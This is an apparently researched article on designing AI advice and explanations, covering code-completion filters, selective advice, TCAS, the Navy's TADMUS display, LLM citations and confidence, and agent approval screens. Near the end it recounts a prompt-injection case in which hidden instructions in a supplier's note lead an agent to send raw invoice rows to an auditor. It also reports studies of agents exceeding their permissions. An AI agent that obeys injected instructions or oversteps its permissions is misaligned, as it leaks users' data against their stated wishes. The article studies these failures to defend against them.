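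The evaluation used two weeks of records from 535 programmers at Microsoft, covering 168,807 suggestions. On data held back for testing, the system could have hidden 25% of suggestions, about 95% of which programmers had rejected. At a second setting, it could have hidden 53%, of which programmers had rejected 91%. But programmers accepted only 22.5% of all suggestions, so the second setting would have hidden about a fifth of the ones they accepted. No programmer used the filter in this evaluation, so the results don't show whether anyone would have worked faster with it.

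The records also did not include what the programmer was doing at the time. In a smaller data set, 21 programmers had labelled their own activity, such as thinking or checking a suggestion. Including those labels raised the accuracy of acceptance predictions from 62% to 84%.

The likelihood that a user will accept a suggestion is a poor basis for choosing *which* suggestion to show. Mozannar and colleagues took 164 programming problems with known solutions and used their model to choose how much of each solution to offer. When the programmer had already written at least one line, the highest-scoring fragment came from the first fifth of the solution in over 60 problems, and in at least 40 of those it was only the first word or symbol. People are more likely to accept a short fragment because it contains less that could be wrong, but it also saves them less work.

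An assistant that starts a conversation is more intrusive than grey text at the cursor. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Kevin Pu and colleagues had 18 programmers try an assistant that offered help unasked. The programmers worked more efficiently with it than with one that only answered requests, but it also disrupted their work. The disruption was milder when the interface showed where the assistant was working and what it was doing.

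A system can choose what kind of help to show as well as when. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with four options: no help, an explanation without a recommendation, both together, or both on request. The system chooses using *offline reinforcement learning*, which uses records of past choices and their results to estimate which option works best in each situation. There were 64 situations, based on the type of question, whether the AI was right, how well the person had done so far, and how much they enjoyed effortful thinking.

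To collect the records, they gave 142 people randomly chosen kinds of help in deciding which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person. They then tested the resulting policies on 316 people and again on 964. In both tests, people made more correct choices with the policy trained for accuracy than when they always saw a recommendation and explanation. In the first test, those who enjoyed effortful thinking got 75% right with this policy, compared with 71% for the AI alone. A policy trained to help people learn was less successful. People learned more with it than with the accuracy policy only in the first test, and only if they did not enjoy effortful thinking.

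The researchers gave the accuracy policy information that no real system has, namely whether the AI was right. The policy mostly gave no help when the AI was wrong. With only two choices, a system with this information could recommend the other choice whenever its first recommendation was wrong. A real system would have to estimate its own reliability, so the gain would probably be smaller.

When help was shown only on request, people who enjoyed effortful thinking opened it 52% of the time, and the others only 21%. A "Show reasons" button may therefore do little for users who are less inclined to check.

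Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, added the cost of disagreement. In their REV-AI framework, an expert decides first, and the system speaks up only if contradicting her is likely to be worthwhile. For a yes-or-no decision, let *q* be the probability that the expert is wrong, *a* the probability that she accepts the advice, and α the cost of making her reconsider, measured in errors. If she is equally likely to accept right and wrong advice, the expected gain is

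*a*(2*q* − 1) − α

Suppose the expert has a 60% chance of being wrong, which would fall to 40% if she accepted the advice. She has a 50% chance of accepting it, and reconsidering counts as 0.05 of an error. Showing her the advice then has a net benefit of 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.05 errors avoided. If her chance of accepting is only 20%, the net benefit is −0.01, so the system doesn't show the advice.

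The framework needs the expert's past decisions, the correct answers, and a safe trial period that records her confidence and whether she accepts advice. The researchers tested it on data about heart disease, loans and staff turnover. In one heart-disease test, the expert was right 83% of the time and an ordinary model 78%. Showing the ordinary model's advice on every case made the results worse, even when disagreement carried no penalty. The selective system either improved the results or avoided making them worse. However, the experts were simulated, and real experts may respond differently.

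Under the formula, the system also shows fewer warnings to people who are unlikely to accept them. A stubborn doctor would receive fewer correct warnings than an open-minded one, and her patients would be less protected. For dangerous errors, a hospital should require the system to show the warning, however unlikely the doctor is to accept it.

### Advice under time pressure

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), people worked on logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens. Some saw the AI's recommendation and explanation immediately, and others only after giving their own answer. Half of the 316 people in the main experiment had a visible timer, and the table shows the results for this half.

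| Help | Time per puzzle | Accuracy | Wrong or second-best advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 seconds | 51% | n/a |
| Advice first | 41 seconds | 74% | 59% |
| Own answer first, then advice | 55 seconds | 76% | 44% |

People who saw the advice first followed bad advice 41% of the time without the timer and 59% of the time with it. But under time pressure, showing the advice first became the fastest method, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two ways of giving advice. Following advice quickly worked well enough because the advice was usually good. If the system were less accurate, or mistakes did more harm, the extra 14 seconds could be worth taking.

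The best choice may also depend on the person. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues found that people who tended to follow bad advice did better on hard puzzles under time pressure when they answered before seeing the advice (70% accuracy) than when the advice came first (55%). A system could identify such people as they work, since behaviour in the first half of the session predicted behaviour in the second.

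Without the timer, people who received advice first on only some puzzles followed bad advice more often than people who received it first on every puzzle. A system that withholds advice when its confidence is low may therefore make the advice it does show more persuasive, and that advice then needs to be more reliable.

### TCAS: commands without reasons

Sometimes there is no time for even a short reason. The FDA covers such cases under its device rules, and aviation has dealt with a similar case for decades. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft by radio. It usually first announces "Traffic, traffic", which gives the crew time to prepare. If the danger continues, it issues a command such as "Climb, climb", typically 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. The pilot should start to respond within about five seconds.

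The cockpit display shows the other aircraft and how fast to climb or descend, but not why the system chose a climb. An important part of the reason may be something the pilot can't see, because if both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate by radio so that one climbs while the other descends. A pilot who goes the other way because of what he sees through the window could fly into the other aircraft's path.

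On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. An air traffic controller had told the Russian crew to descend. Their collision avoidance system, TCAS, then issued a command to climb, but the controller did not know this and the crew kept following his instruction. The cargo plane's crew also descended, following their own TCAS command. German investigators found that the Russian crew had acted against the TCAS command, and that the international rules on using the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. The rules now clearly direct pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

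Pilots learn the basis for these commands in training, including what the system measures, how two aircraft coordinate, and which warnings, such as a stall warning, take priority. In the air they need only recognize the command and carry it out.

This means that safety depends mostly on certification. Since the commands are usually right, a pilot who can't tell good ones from bad does best to obey them all, but then he is only as safe as the system. The people who approve the system therefore have to examine not only its average performance but also rare encounters, such as one in which the other pilot ignores his command or that pilot's aircraft reports the wrong height.

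Pilots have no time to question a TCAS command, so problems with it have to be found in a later review, which depends on the kind of record that EASA wants AI systems to keep. Such reviews led to two changes in a later version of TCAS. One made the system better at reversing its commands when the other aircraft doesn't follow its own commands. The other replaced the command "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which told pilots to climb or descend more slowly, with "Level off, level off", because some pilots had responded to the old command by doing the opposite.

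## Wording and laying out the explanation

An explanation can give the right fact at the right moment and still fail. The user may misunderstand its wording, as some pilots misread the TCAS command, or never look at the part of the screen it is on.

### Answering the question the user has

Tim Miller reviewed more than 250 papers from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science for *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He found that people who ask why something happened usually want a contrastive explanation, which tells them why it happened instead of something else they had expected. They also want a selective explanation, since hardly anyone expects to hear the complete cause of an event. A contrastive question can be answered selectively because, as the philosopher Peter Lipton argued according to *Explainable AI* (2017), the person answering needs to know only how the two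 cases differ, not every cause of either.

Suppose the vancomycin program gives this explanation:

> 1,000 mg every 12 hours. Factors considered: age, weight, kidney function, type of infection, target exposure. Confidence: high.

All of it is true, but a nurse who expected 750 mg because the patient is old can't tell why the program chose more. A contrastive version answers her:

> 1,000 mg, not 750 mg, because 750 mg would give an exposure of 375, below the target of 400. 1,000 mg gives 500.

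She can check both figures by dividing the daily dose by the clearance of 4 litres an hour. The new version leaves out his weight and the type of infection, which are the same whichever dose he gets.

A contrast can leave out too much for the same reason. Both doses rely on Monday's kidney test, so the comparison leaves it out. If the patient's clearance has halved, the exposures will be 750 and 1,000, both above the upper limit of 600. When the options share a doubtful fact, the explanation therefore needs another sentence, such as "Both figures assume that his kidneys work as well as they did on Monday."

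Buçinca and colleagues distinguish contrastive explanations from *counterfactual* ones, which describe a small change in the inputs that would have changed the output. For this patient, a counterfactual would be "If his clearance were below 3.3 litres an hour, 1,000 mg would be too much." From this, the nurse learns how far his kidney function would have to fall before the dose became wrong. When there are only two possible outputs, the two kinds of explanation are hard to tell apart.

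### Evidence for and against

One difference settled the choice of dose, but often several facts point in different directions. The *weight of evidence* measures how strongly each fact supports or opposes a hypothesis. David Alvarez-Melis and colleagues proposed it for explaining machine-learning models in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021). It uses odds, which are the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

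log(final odds) = log(starting odds) + Σ log[ *p*(fact | hypothesis) / *p*(fact | alternative) ]

The ratio in square brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. If the fact is more common when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, the ratio is above 1 and its logarithm is positive.

Suppose a doctor wonders whether the vomiting patient's kidneys have begun to fail. One in five patients like him has failing kidneys, so the starting odds are 1 to 4. The likelihood ratios in the table are invented, and the table uses logarithms to base 2, so each point doubles the odds.

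| Fact | Likelihood ratio | Against | For | Points |
|---|---|---:|:---|---|
| Starting odds of 1 to 4 | | ████ | | −2.0 |
| Little urine since morning | 6 | | █████ | +2.6 |
| Repeated vomiting | 3 | | ███ | +1.6 |
| Normal kidney test on Monday | 0.5 | ██ | | −1.0 |
| **Result** | | | ██ | +1.2 |

The final odds are ¼ × 6 × 3 × 0.5 = 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 69%. The starting odds need their own bar, because the three facts alone would suggest odds of 9 to 1, or 90%.

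Alvarez-Melis and colleagues cite evidence that people think naturally in logarithms of odds, including an 1885 study in which people's stated confidence was proportional to the logarithm of the odds. Some readers may still struggle with the chart. Kornowicz (2024) tested bar charts of evidence in a pretest for *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* and added a description in words because people did not understand the charts well.

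Adding up the bars is valid only if the facts are independent given whether the hypothesis is true. Among patients with failing kidneys, those who vomit must be as likely to pass little urine as those who don't, and the same must hold among patients with healthy kidneys. This condition fails here because vomiting can cause dehydration, which reduces urine even when the kidneys are healthy. Suppose that among patients who vomit repeatedly, 90% of those with failing kidneys pass little urine, but so do 60% of those with healthy kidneys. For these patients, the likelihood ratio for low urine is 1.5 instead of 6. The final odds are then ¼ × 3 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.56 to 1, a probability of 36%, whereas the display treats the facts as independent and gives 69%.

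A program can avoid this by calculating each weight given the facts it has already counted, using the conditional formula in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024). The total is then right, but the bars depend on the order in which the facts are counted. If vomiting comes first, it gets +1.6 and low urine gets +0.6. If low urine comes first, it gets +2.6 and vomiting gets −0.4, because vomiting is a harmless explanation for the low urine. A doctor would be confused to see vomiting count for kidney failure on one screen and against it on another. It is simpler to give closely related facts one bar, here +2.2 for "vomiting and little urine".

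### The Navy's list of grounds

In July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after the crew mistook it for an attacking aircraft. The congressional investigation suggested that stress may have played a part, and the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the display that the programme produced.

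Officers in a ship's combat centre mostly identify an aircraft by matching its behaviour to patterns they know. When the data don't fit a known pattern, they try to build a story that explains the data. In simulations, experienced teams confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered a descending aircraft as climbing, and sometimes kept their first assessment of an aircraft whatever they learned later.

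One panel of the display, "Basis for Assessment", was meant to help with the difficult cases. For a selected aircraft, it listed the evidence for the current assessment, the evidence against it, what was unknown, and the assumptions an officer had to make to accept it. Calling an aircraft a threat, for example, might require assuming that it carried a weapon. An officer who saw that assumption could send a friendly aircraft to look. A bar chart of evidence leaves out such assumptions, which may be the most useful things for the user to check.

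Eight expert teams each worked through two simulated missions with their usual equipment and two with the new display added. With the display, they identified significantly more of the critical aircraft and ships early and midway through the missions, but not late, when the threats may have been obvious anyway. They were more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats, and they spent less time asking each other for basic data. The officers rated the display's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7.

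This is encouraging evidence from experts for the display as a whole, but it shows little about the list of grounds, because the researchers could not test the panels separately. Officers mostly used the panels that gave a quick overview. They rated "Basis for Assessment" as a substantial help when the data conflicted and they had time to read it, and as useful for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft. Morrison and colleagues did not report whether it prevented any such attacks. They also tested a slightly earlier version than the one they describe.

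### Making the check cheap

*Verification cost* is the time and effort a user needs to check a recommendation. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh it against the benefit of being right. Suppose an AI is wrong in 15% of cases, a check catches 60% of its errors, and each uncaught error loses the user 40 points. A check then gains 0.15 × 0.6 × 40 = 3.6 points on average. A sensible user would skip a check that takes 5 points' worth of effort, but would do it if a better explanation cut the effort to 2 points.

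The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. Adding an explanation reduced overreliance in harder mazes, where finding the route unaided took much more effort than checking the explanation, but not in easy ones. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. People also relied less on the AI's wrong answers when they earned more for answering correctly.

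Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. In one experiment, participants judged the nutritional content of a meal from a photo, and the explanation listed estimates for each ingredient. Checking those estimates was about as much work as judging the meal.

A proposed route through a maze is easy to check, because anyone who follows it can see whether it reaches the exit. A nurse can't confirm that a dose is right in the same way, but a designer can make parts of the explanation easy to check, for example by printing the division and linking the date of the kidney test to the laboratory report.

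### Does an explanation have to be checkable?

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) that an explanation helps people decide only if it lets them verify the AI's recommendation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman disagree in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025).

Their argument begins with an ideal decision-maker who sees all of a model's inputs and its prediction. She can learn nothing new from an explanation calculated from these. So if explanations help real people, it must be because people miss some of the information in the inputs or don't use it well. An explanation can help with either problem without proving that the answer is right. For instance, a statement of the model's overall accuracy can't verify any single answer, but a low figure can prompt a user to rely more on her own knowledge.

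Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that influenced the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. Highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlighting can't help anyone verify an answer, so some of the benefit probably came from something else, perhaps closer reading.

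Fok and Weld's rule is a good guide when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, as in a maze. It is too strict for the nurse, who can't verify the dose from "Tested only on patients with stable kidney function" but can learn from it that the vomiting matters.

### Who decides first

Even an easy check is useless if the user accepts the answer before checking it. *Cognitive forcing* means designing the screen so that the user has to think when deciding. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a photographed meal. One group made their own choice before seeing the AI's, another waited 30 seconds for it, and a third had to click a button to see it.

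All three groups saw the same explanation as people who got the AI's suggestion immediately. Taken together, they accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the explanation at once, with or without a statement of the AI's confidence. When the AI was wrong, they still did worse than they would have done without it. The designs that reduced overreliance the most also received the worst ratings, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

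Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing also made people accept fewer *correct* suggestions. Answering first also takes longer, as it did in Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles. A gentler method is for the AI to ask questions about the decision. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), such questions helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones, although people still tended to follow the wrong ones.

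### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposed *evaluative AI*, which makes no recommendation. The machine may rule out unlikely options, but the user chooses which of the rest to examine, and the machine then gives the evidence for and against each one. A doctor who suspects pneumonia would see the evidence for and against it, and could then ask for the same on influenza.

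In *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), 302 people judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's answer and the weights of evidence for it. Another saw the same weights without the answer, and a third saw the weights for all three price ranges but no answer.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Average total time |
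|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and its evidence | 74% | 18% | 17.9 minutes |
| Evidence for a hidden answer | 54% | 41% | 18.6 minutes |
| Evidence for every option | 53% | 24% | 18.1 minutes |

People who saw evidence for every option also gave the most accurate probabilities, and they took no longer. But the researchers had chosen houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Compared with the first group, the third rejected about 21 percentage points more of the wrong answers and 7 more of the right ones. If both groups behaved the same way with a model that was right 85% of the time, the third would catch at most 3 more errors per 100 cases than the first, but reject nearly 6 more right answers. The third group's advantage would disappear once the model's accuracy passed about 76%.

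Evidence can also mislead people when it is shown without a recommendation. For one house, all the evidence for "medium" was positive and there was strong evidence against "high". In a follow-up with 95 people who explained their choices, everyone chose "medium", but the right answer was "high".

Kornowicz's test was closer to Miller's proposal, since people had to click to see the evidence. The 375 participants estimated the probability that each of four Germans earned more than the median income. Those with evaluative AI did no better than people without help, and took about 52 seconds per estimate instead of 41. Only 63% of them opened the evidence in every round. The AI was hardly better than the participants, so it had little room to improve their estimates.

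In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people decided whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Accuracy was similar with and without recommendations, but the errors were different. Suppose two people each get 80 of 100 cases right. One reports five themes that aren't there and misses fifteen real ones, and the other does the reverse. The second needs less evidence to say yes. Recommendations lowered participants' threshold for saying yes, and affected those who knew more about such puzzles just as much. People shown only evidence had about the same threshold as people with no AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those shown only a recommendation. On a warship, a lower threshold for calling an aircraft hostile would mean more mistakes like the one on the Vincennes, even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

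Doctors under time pressure may still need the recommendation. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 emergency clinicians limited time to decide whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians made more correct decisions with an AI summary of the case and a recommendation than with no AI. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions, but its results also did not differ significantly from those of the summary with a recommendation. Neither form of help took extra time. The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many clinicians had already decided, so it often served as a second opinion. Most preferred having it, but others thought it lacked nuance and could bias them.

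These trials support showing the recommendation first when it is usually right and seconds matter. Asking for the user's judgment first makes more sense when mistakes are serious and the user has information the machine lacks. Showing only the evidence is easiest to justify when the machine is often wrong, but even then it helps only if people read the evidence.

### Layers, words and positions

A screen can show the explanation in layers. For the vancomycin dose, the first layer would give the action, compare it with 750 mg and state the assumption about the kidneys. A second could hold the evidence for and against, and a third the full data and the validation study. The TADMUS display similarly gave a short summary of each aircraft and put detailed alerts in a pop-up window. But more than a third of Kornowicz's evaluative AI group left some of the evidence unopened, so a fact that could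 reverse the decision belongs in the first layer.

Designers can express uncertainty in numbers or in words. Le and colleagues describe a seven-step scale for evidence, from "decisive against" through "not significant" to "decisive in favor". Words are quick to read, but one doctor may take "likely" to mean 60% and another 90%. A number avoids that problem but can look more exact than it is. The kidney calculation gave 69% or 36% depending on how it accounted for dehydration, so "69%" alone would mislead. "Between 35% and 70%, depending on whether dehydration explains the low urine" gives the range and lets the doctor see what to check.

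Items should also stay in the same places, as they did on Vista's screens. The TADMUS designers arranged the panels side by side so that no window covered important data, but they made one row of buttons, one for each of the most urgent aircraft, change order as priorities changed. They wanted the movement to catch the officers' attention. It probably did, but an officer who reached for the third button from habit could select the wrong aircraft, and these officers already confused track numbers under stress. Changing an item's colour without moving it is a safer way to attract attention.

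## Recommendations from language-model assistants and agents

A language model writes a new explanation for each answer, whereas a dosing program can show only the kinds of reasons its designers prepared. The model can explain a wrong answer as easily as a right one, and it may cite web pages that don't support what it wrote. If the model controls an *agent*, which is software that takes actions such as editing files or sending email, it may also prompt a person for permission to act.

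### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, easily got ChatGPT to give reasons for wrong answers. They chose 12 two-choice factual questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong. For each question, they asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, and it wrote a paragraph defending that answer.

They then gave 308 Americans eight questions each, with help from a fictional assistant called Theta that was right half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The last column averages the results for right and wrong answers.

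| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether its answer was right or wrong. They also made people less curious. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, an explanation lowered the share who said they would probably ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. Sources made people agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones.

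Sources alone gave the best overall result here, but only because Theta was wrong so often. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right more than about 57% of the time, showing both an explanation and sources would do best.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one still gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. More careful people may have been more likely to open sources, which could explain the difference.

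Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the contradictory explanations 70% of the time and the consistent ones 83% of the time. The two sets of explanations were about different questions, so the contradictions may not account for the whole difference. Many readers missed the contradictions, so software could look for them and highlight them.

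### Whether the citations hold up

Kim and colleagues used sources that were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but ordinary users cannot be sure of getting such sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, drawn from real requests to the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

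Even when most citations support their claims, many answers will have at least one that doesn't. The audit *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) collected 2,848 answers from four AI search engines. About 91% had citations, with an average of nine each. If each citation in a nine-citation answer independently has a 94% chance of supporting its claim, all nine will do so in 57% of such answers. If the chance is 78%, that falls to 11%.

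*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) compared 14 models on whether their links worked, whether the pages were on the right topic, and whether the facts matched. The models had the most trouble with the facts. When they searched more deeply, their factual accuracy fell, while the other two measures stayed stable. A reader who only confirms that a link opens a page on the right topic has therefore not checked the facts.

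An assistant's citations can also all support its claims and still leave out the sources that matter. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small model meant for personal devices. The model's citation recall, the share of the sources it should have cited that it did cite, stayed near 40%.

The citations also list only some of the inputs. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) analysed real conversations and found that ChatGPT cited about 13% of the search results it retrieved, and Grok about 2%. The user can't tell whether the uncited results were irrelevant or contradicted the answer.

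Designers can make claims easier to check by showing the relevant passage beside each one. Software can confirm that the passage appears on the source page, so the reader only has to judge whether it supports the claim.

### How sure the model is and how sure it sounds

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, but users normally see only its text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information users lose by seeing only the text. The 301 participants each read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

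The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1. The models' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' usual explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, so they missed most of the information the models had about which answers were right.

Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Explanations that opened with "I am not sure" made people less confident. The researchers selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the probability the model assigned to its answer. From these they estimated that matching the wording to the probability would help people recognize doubtful answers.

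However, matched wording did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most people lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across these experiments, when participants changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning is more useful if it comes with something the user can do, such as asking an expert.

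Checking the model's own confidence also leaves many errors undetected. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average score of 0.79 on the same measure across 30 combinations of model and task. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time withholds its least confident answers until only 5% of the answers it still gives are wrong. This discards more than half of its right answers, so out of 100 answers, the user would get at most 37 right ones and about two wrong ones.

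### What visible reasoning does to readers

The reasoning that an assistant shows, in full or in summary, can change what readers believe even when it is unfaithful.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of which were wrong. Each group had 25 people.

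| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. But in their study, reasoning did not change how often people accepted wrong answers, and the figures support the conclusion better for one-sided arguments. People did best on wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, but each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a seven-point gap could easily be due to chance.

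Participants also misjudged which text showed how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for this in 83% of cases, although a different model had written it afterwards, and the actual reasoning in 56.5%. When they found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, even though half were wrong.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) studied people reading flawed chains of reasoning. Those who agreed with the model and trusted it more tended to notice fewer errors. Readers often did not notice when steps were omitted, perhaps because they filled in the gaps themselves.

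*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a small study. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions about how far one party should trust another, and a model's explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. These average gains don't show what happened when an explanation was wrong, which is when higher confidence does harm.

### What to show before an agent acts

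A user who receives advice has a chance to notice a mistake before she acts, but once she approves an agent's request, the action may happen immediately. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the request itself looks harmless.

A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, an attack called *prompt injection*, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, and the file name doesn't look suspicious.

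The table shows what she needs to know. The last two entries are added for illustration.

| Question | Answer in this case |
|---|---|
| What will the agent do? | Send an email with an attachment |
| To what, and to whom? | report.csv, to the outside auditor |
| Why? | To finish the reconciliation, according to the agent |
| On whose instruction? | The user asked for totals; a supplier's note asked for the raw rows |
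| What could it affect? | The auditor will receive data that the user said not to send |
| Can she undo it? | No, once the email has gone |
| What has nobody checked? | Whether the rows include bank details |

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added exact details such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth connected the same facts to state the consequence: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and sending it would give those rows to the auditor.

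| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Instruction and consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from stating the consequence is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The statement did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two screens.

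Even the best screen would be a poor way to handle every request. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and people behave as they did in the experiment. They would refuse about eight of the unsafe requests but also about 140 harmless ones, and the reviews would take around nine hours. In practice, they would probably stop reading long before the end.

### How often people read the request

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this *approval fatigue*, the equivalent of doctors' alert fatigue. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked by default before running commands or changing files.

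According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This doesn't prove that users aren't reading the requests, because careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

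The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic was using the results to justify replacing most of these requests with an automatic check.

People describe themselves as more attentive than this. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. About three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

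In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 users said they read requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to stop the requests. Salerno and colleagues warn that software should not treat repeated approval as evidence of a lasting preference, since the user may have been tired or in a hurry.

### Fewer requests, or better-grouped ones

In Claude Code, Anthropic's *auto mode* runs actions that a separate classifier judges safe and blocks risky ones. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed only six that testers had refused.

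Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the experiment. It still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

One approval can also cover several similar actions, within limits. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* restricts each "Always Allow" to a specific boundary, such as a set of files, while the ordinary version used for comparison allowed any use of the tool. A tired user who clicks the button therefore grants much less access.

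Salerno and colleagues found that rules users wrote in advance blocked less overreach by an AI agent than either individual approvals or automatic review. In their study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them later, and they then approved most of the actions that went too far.

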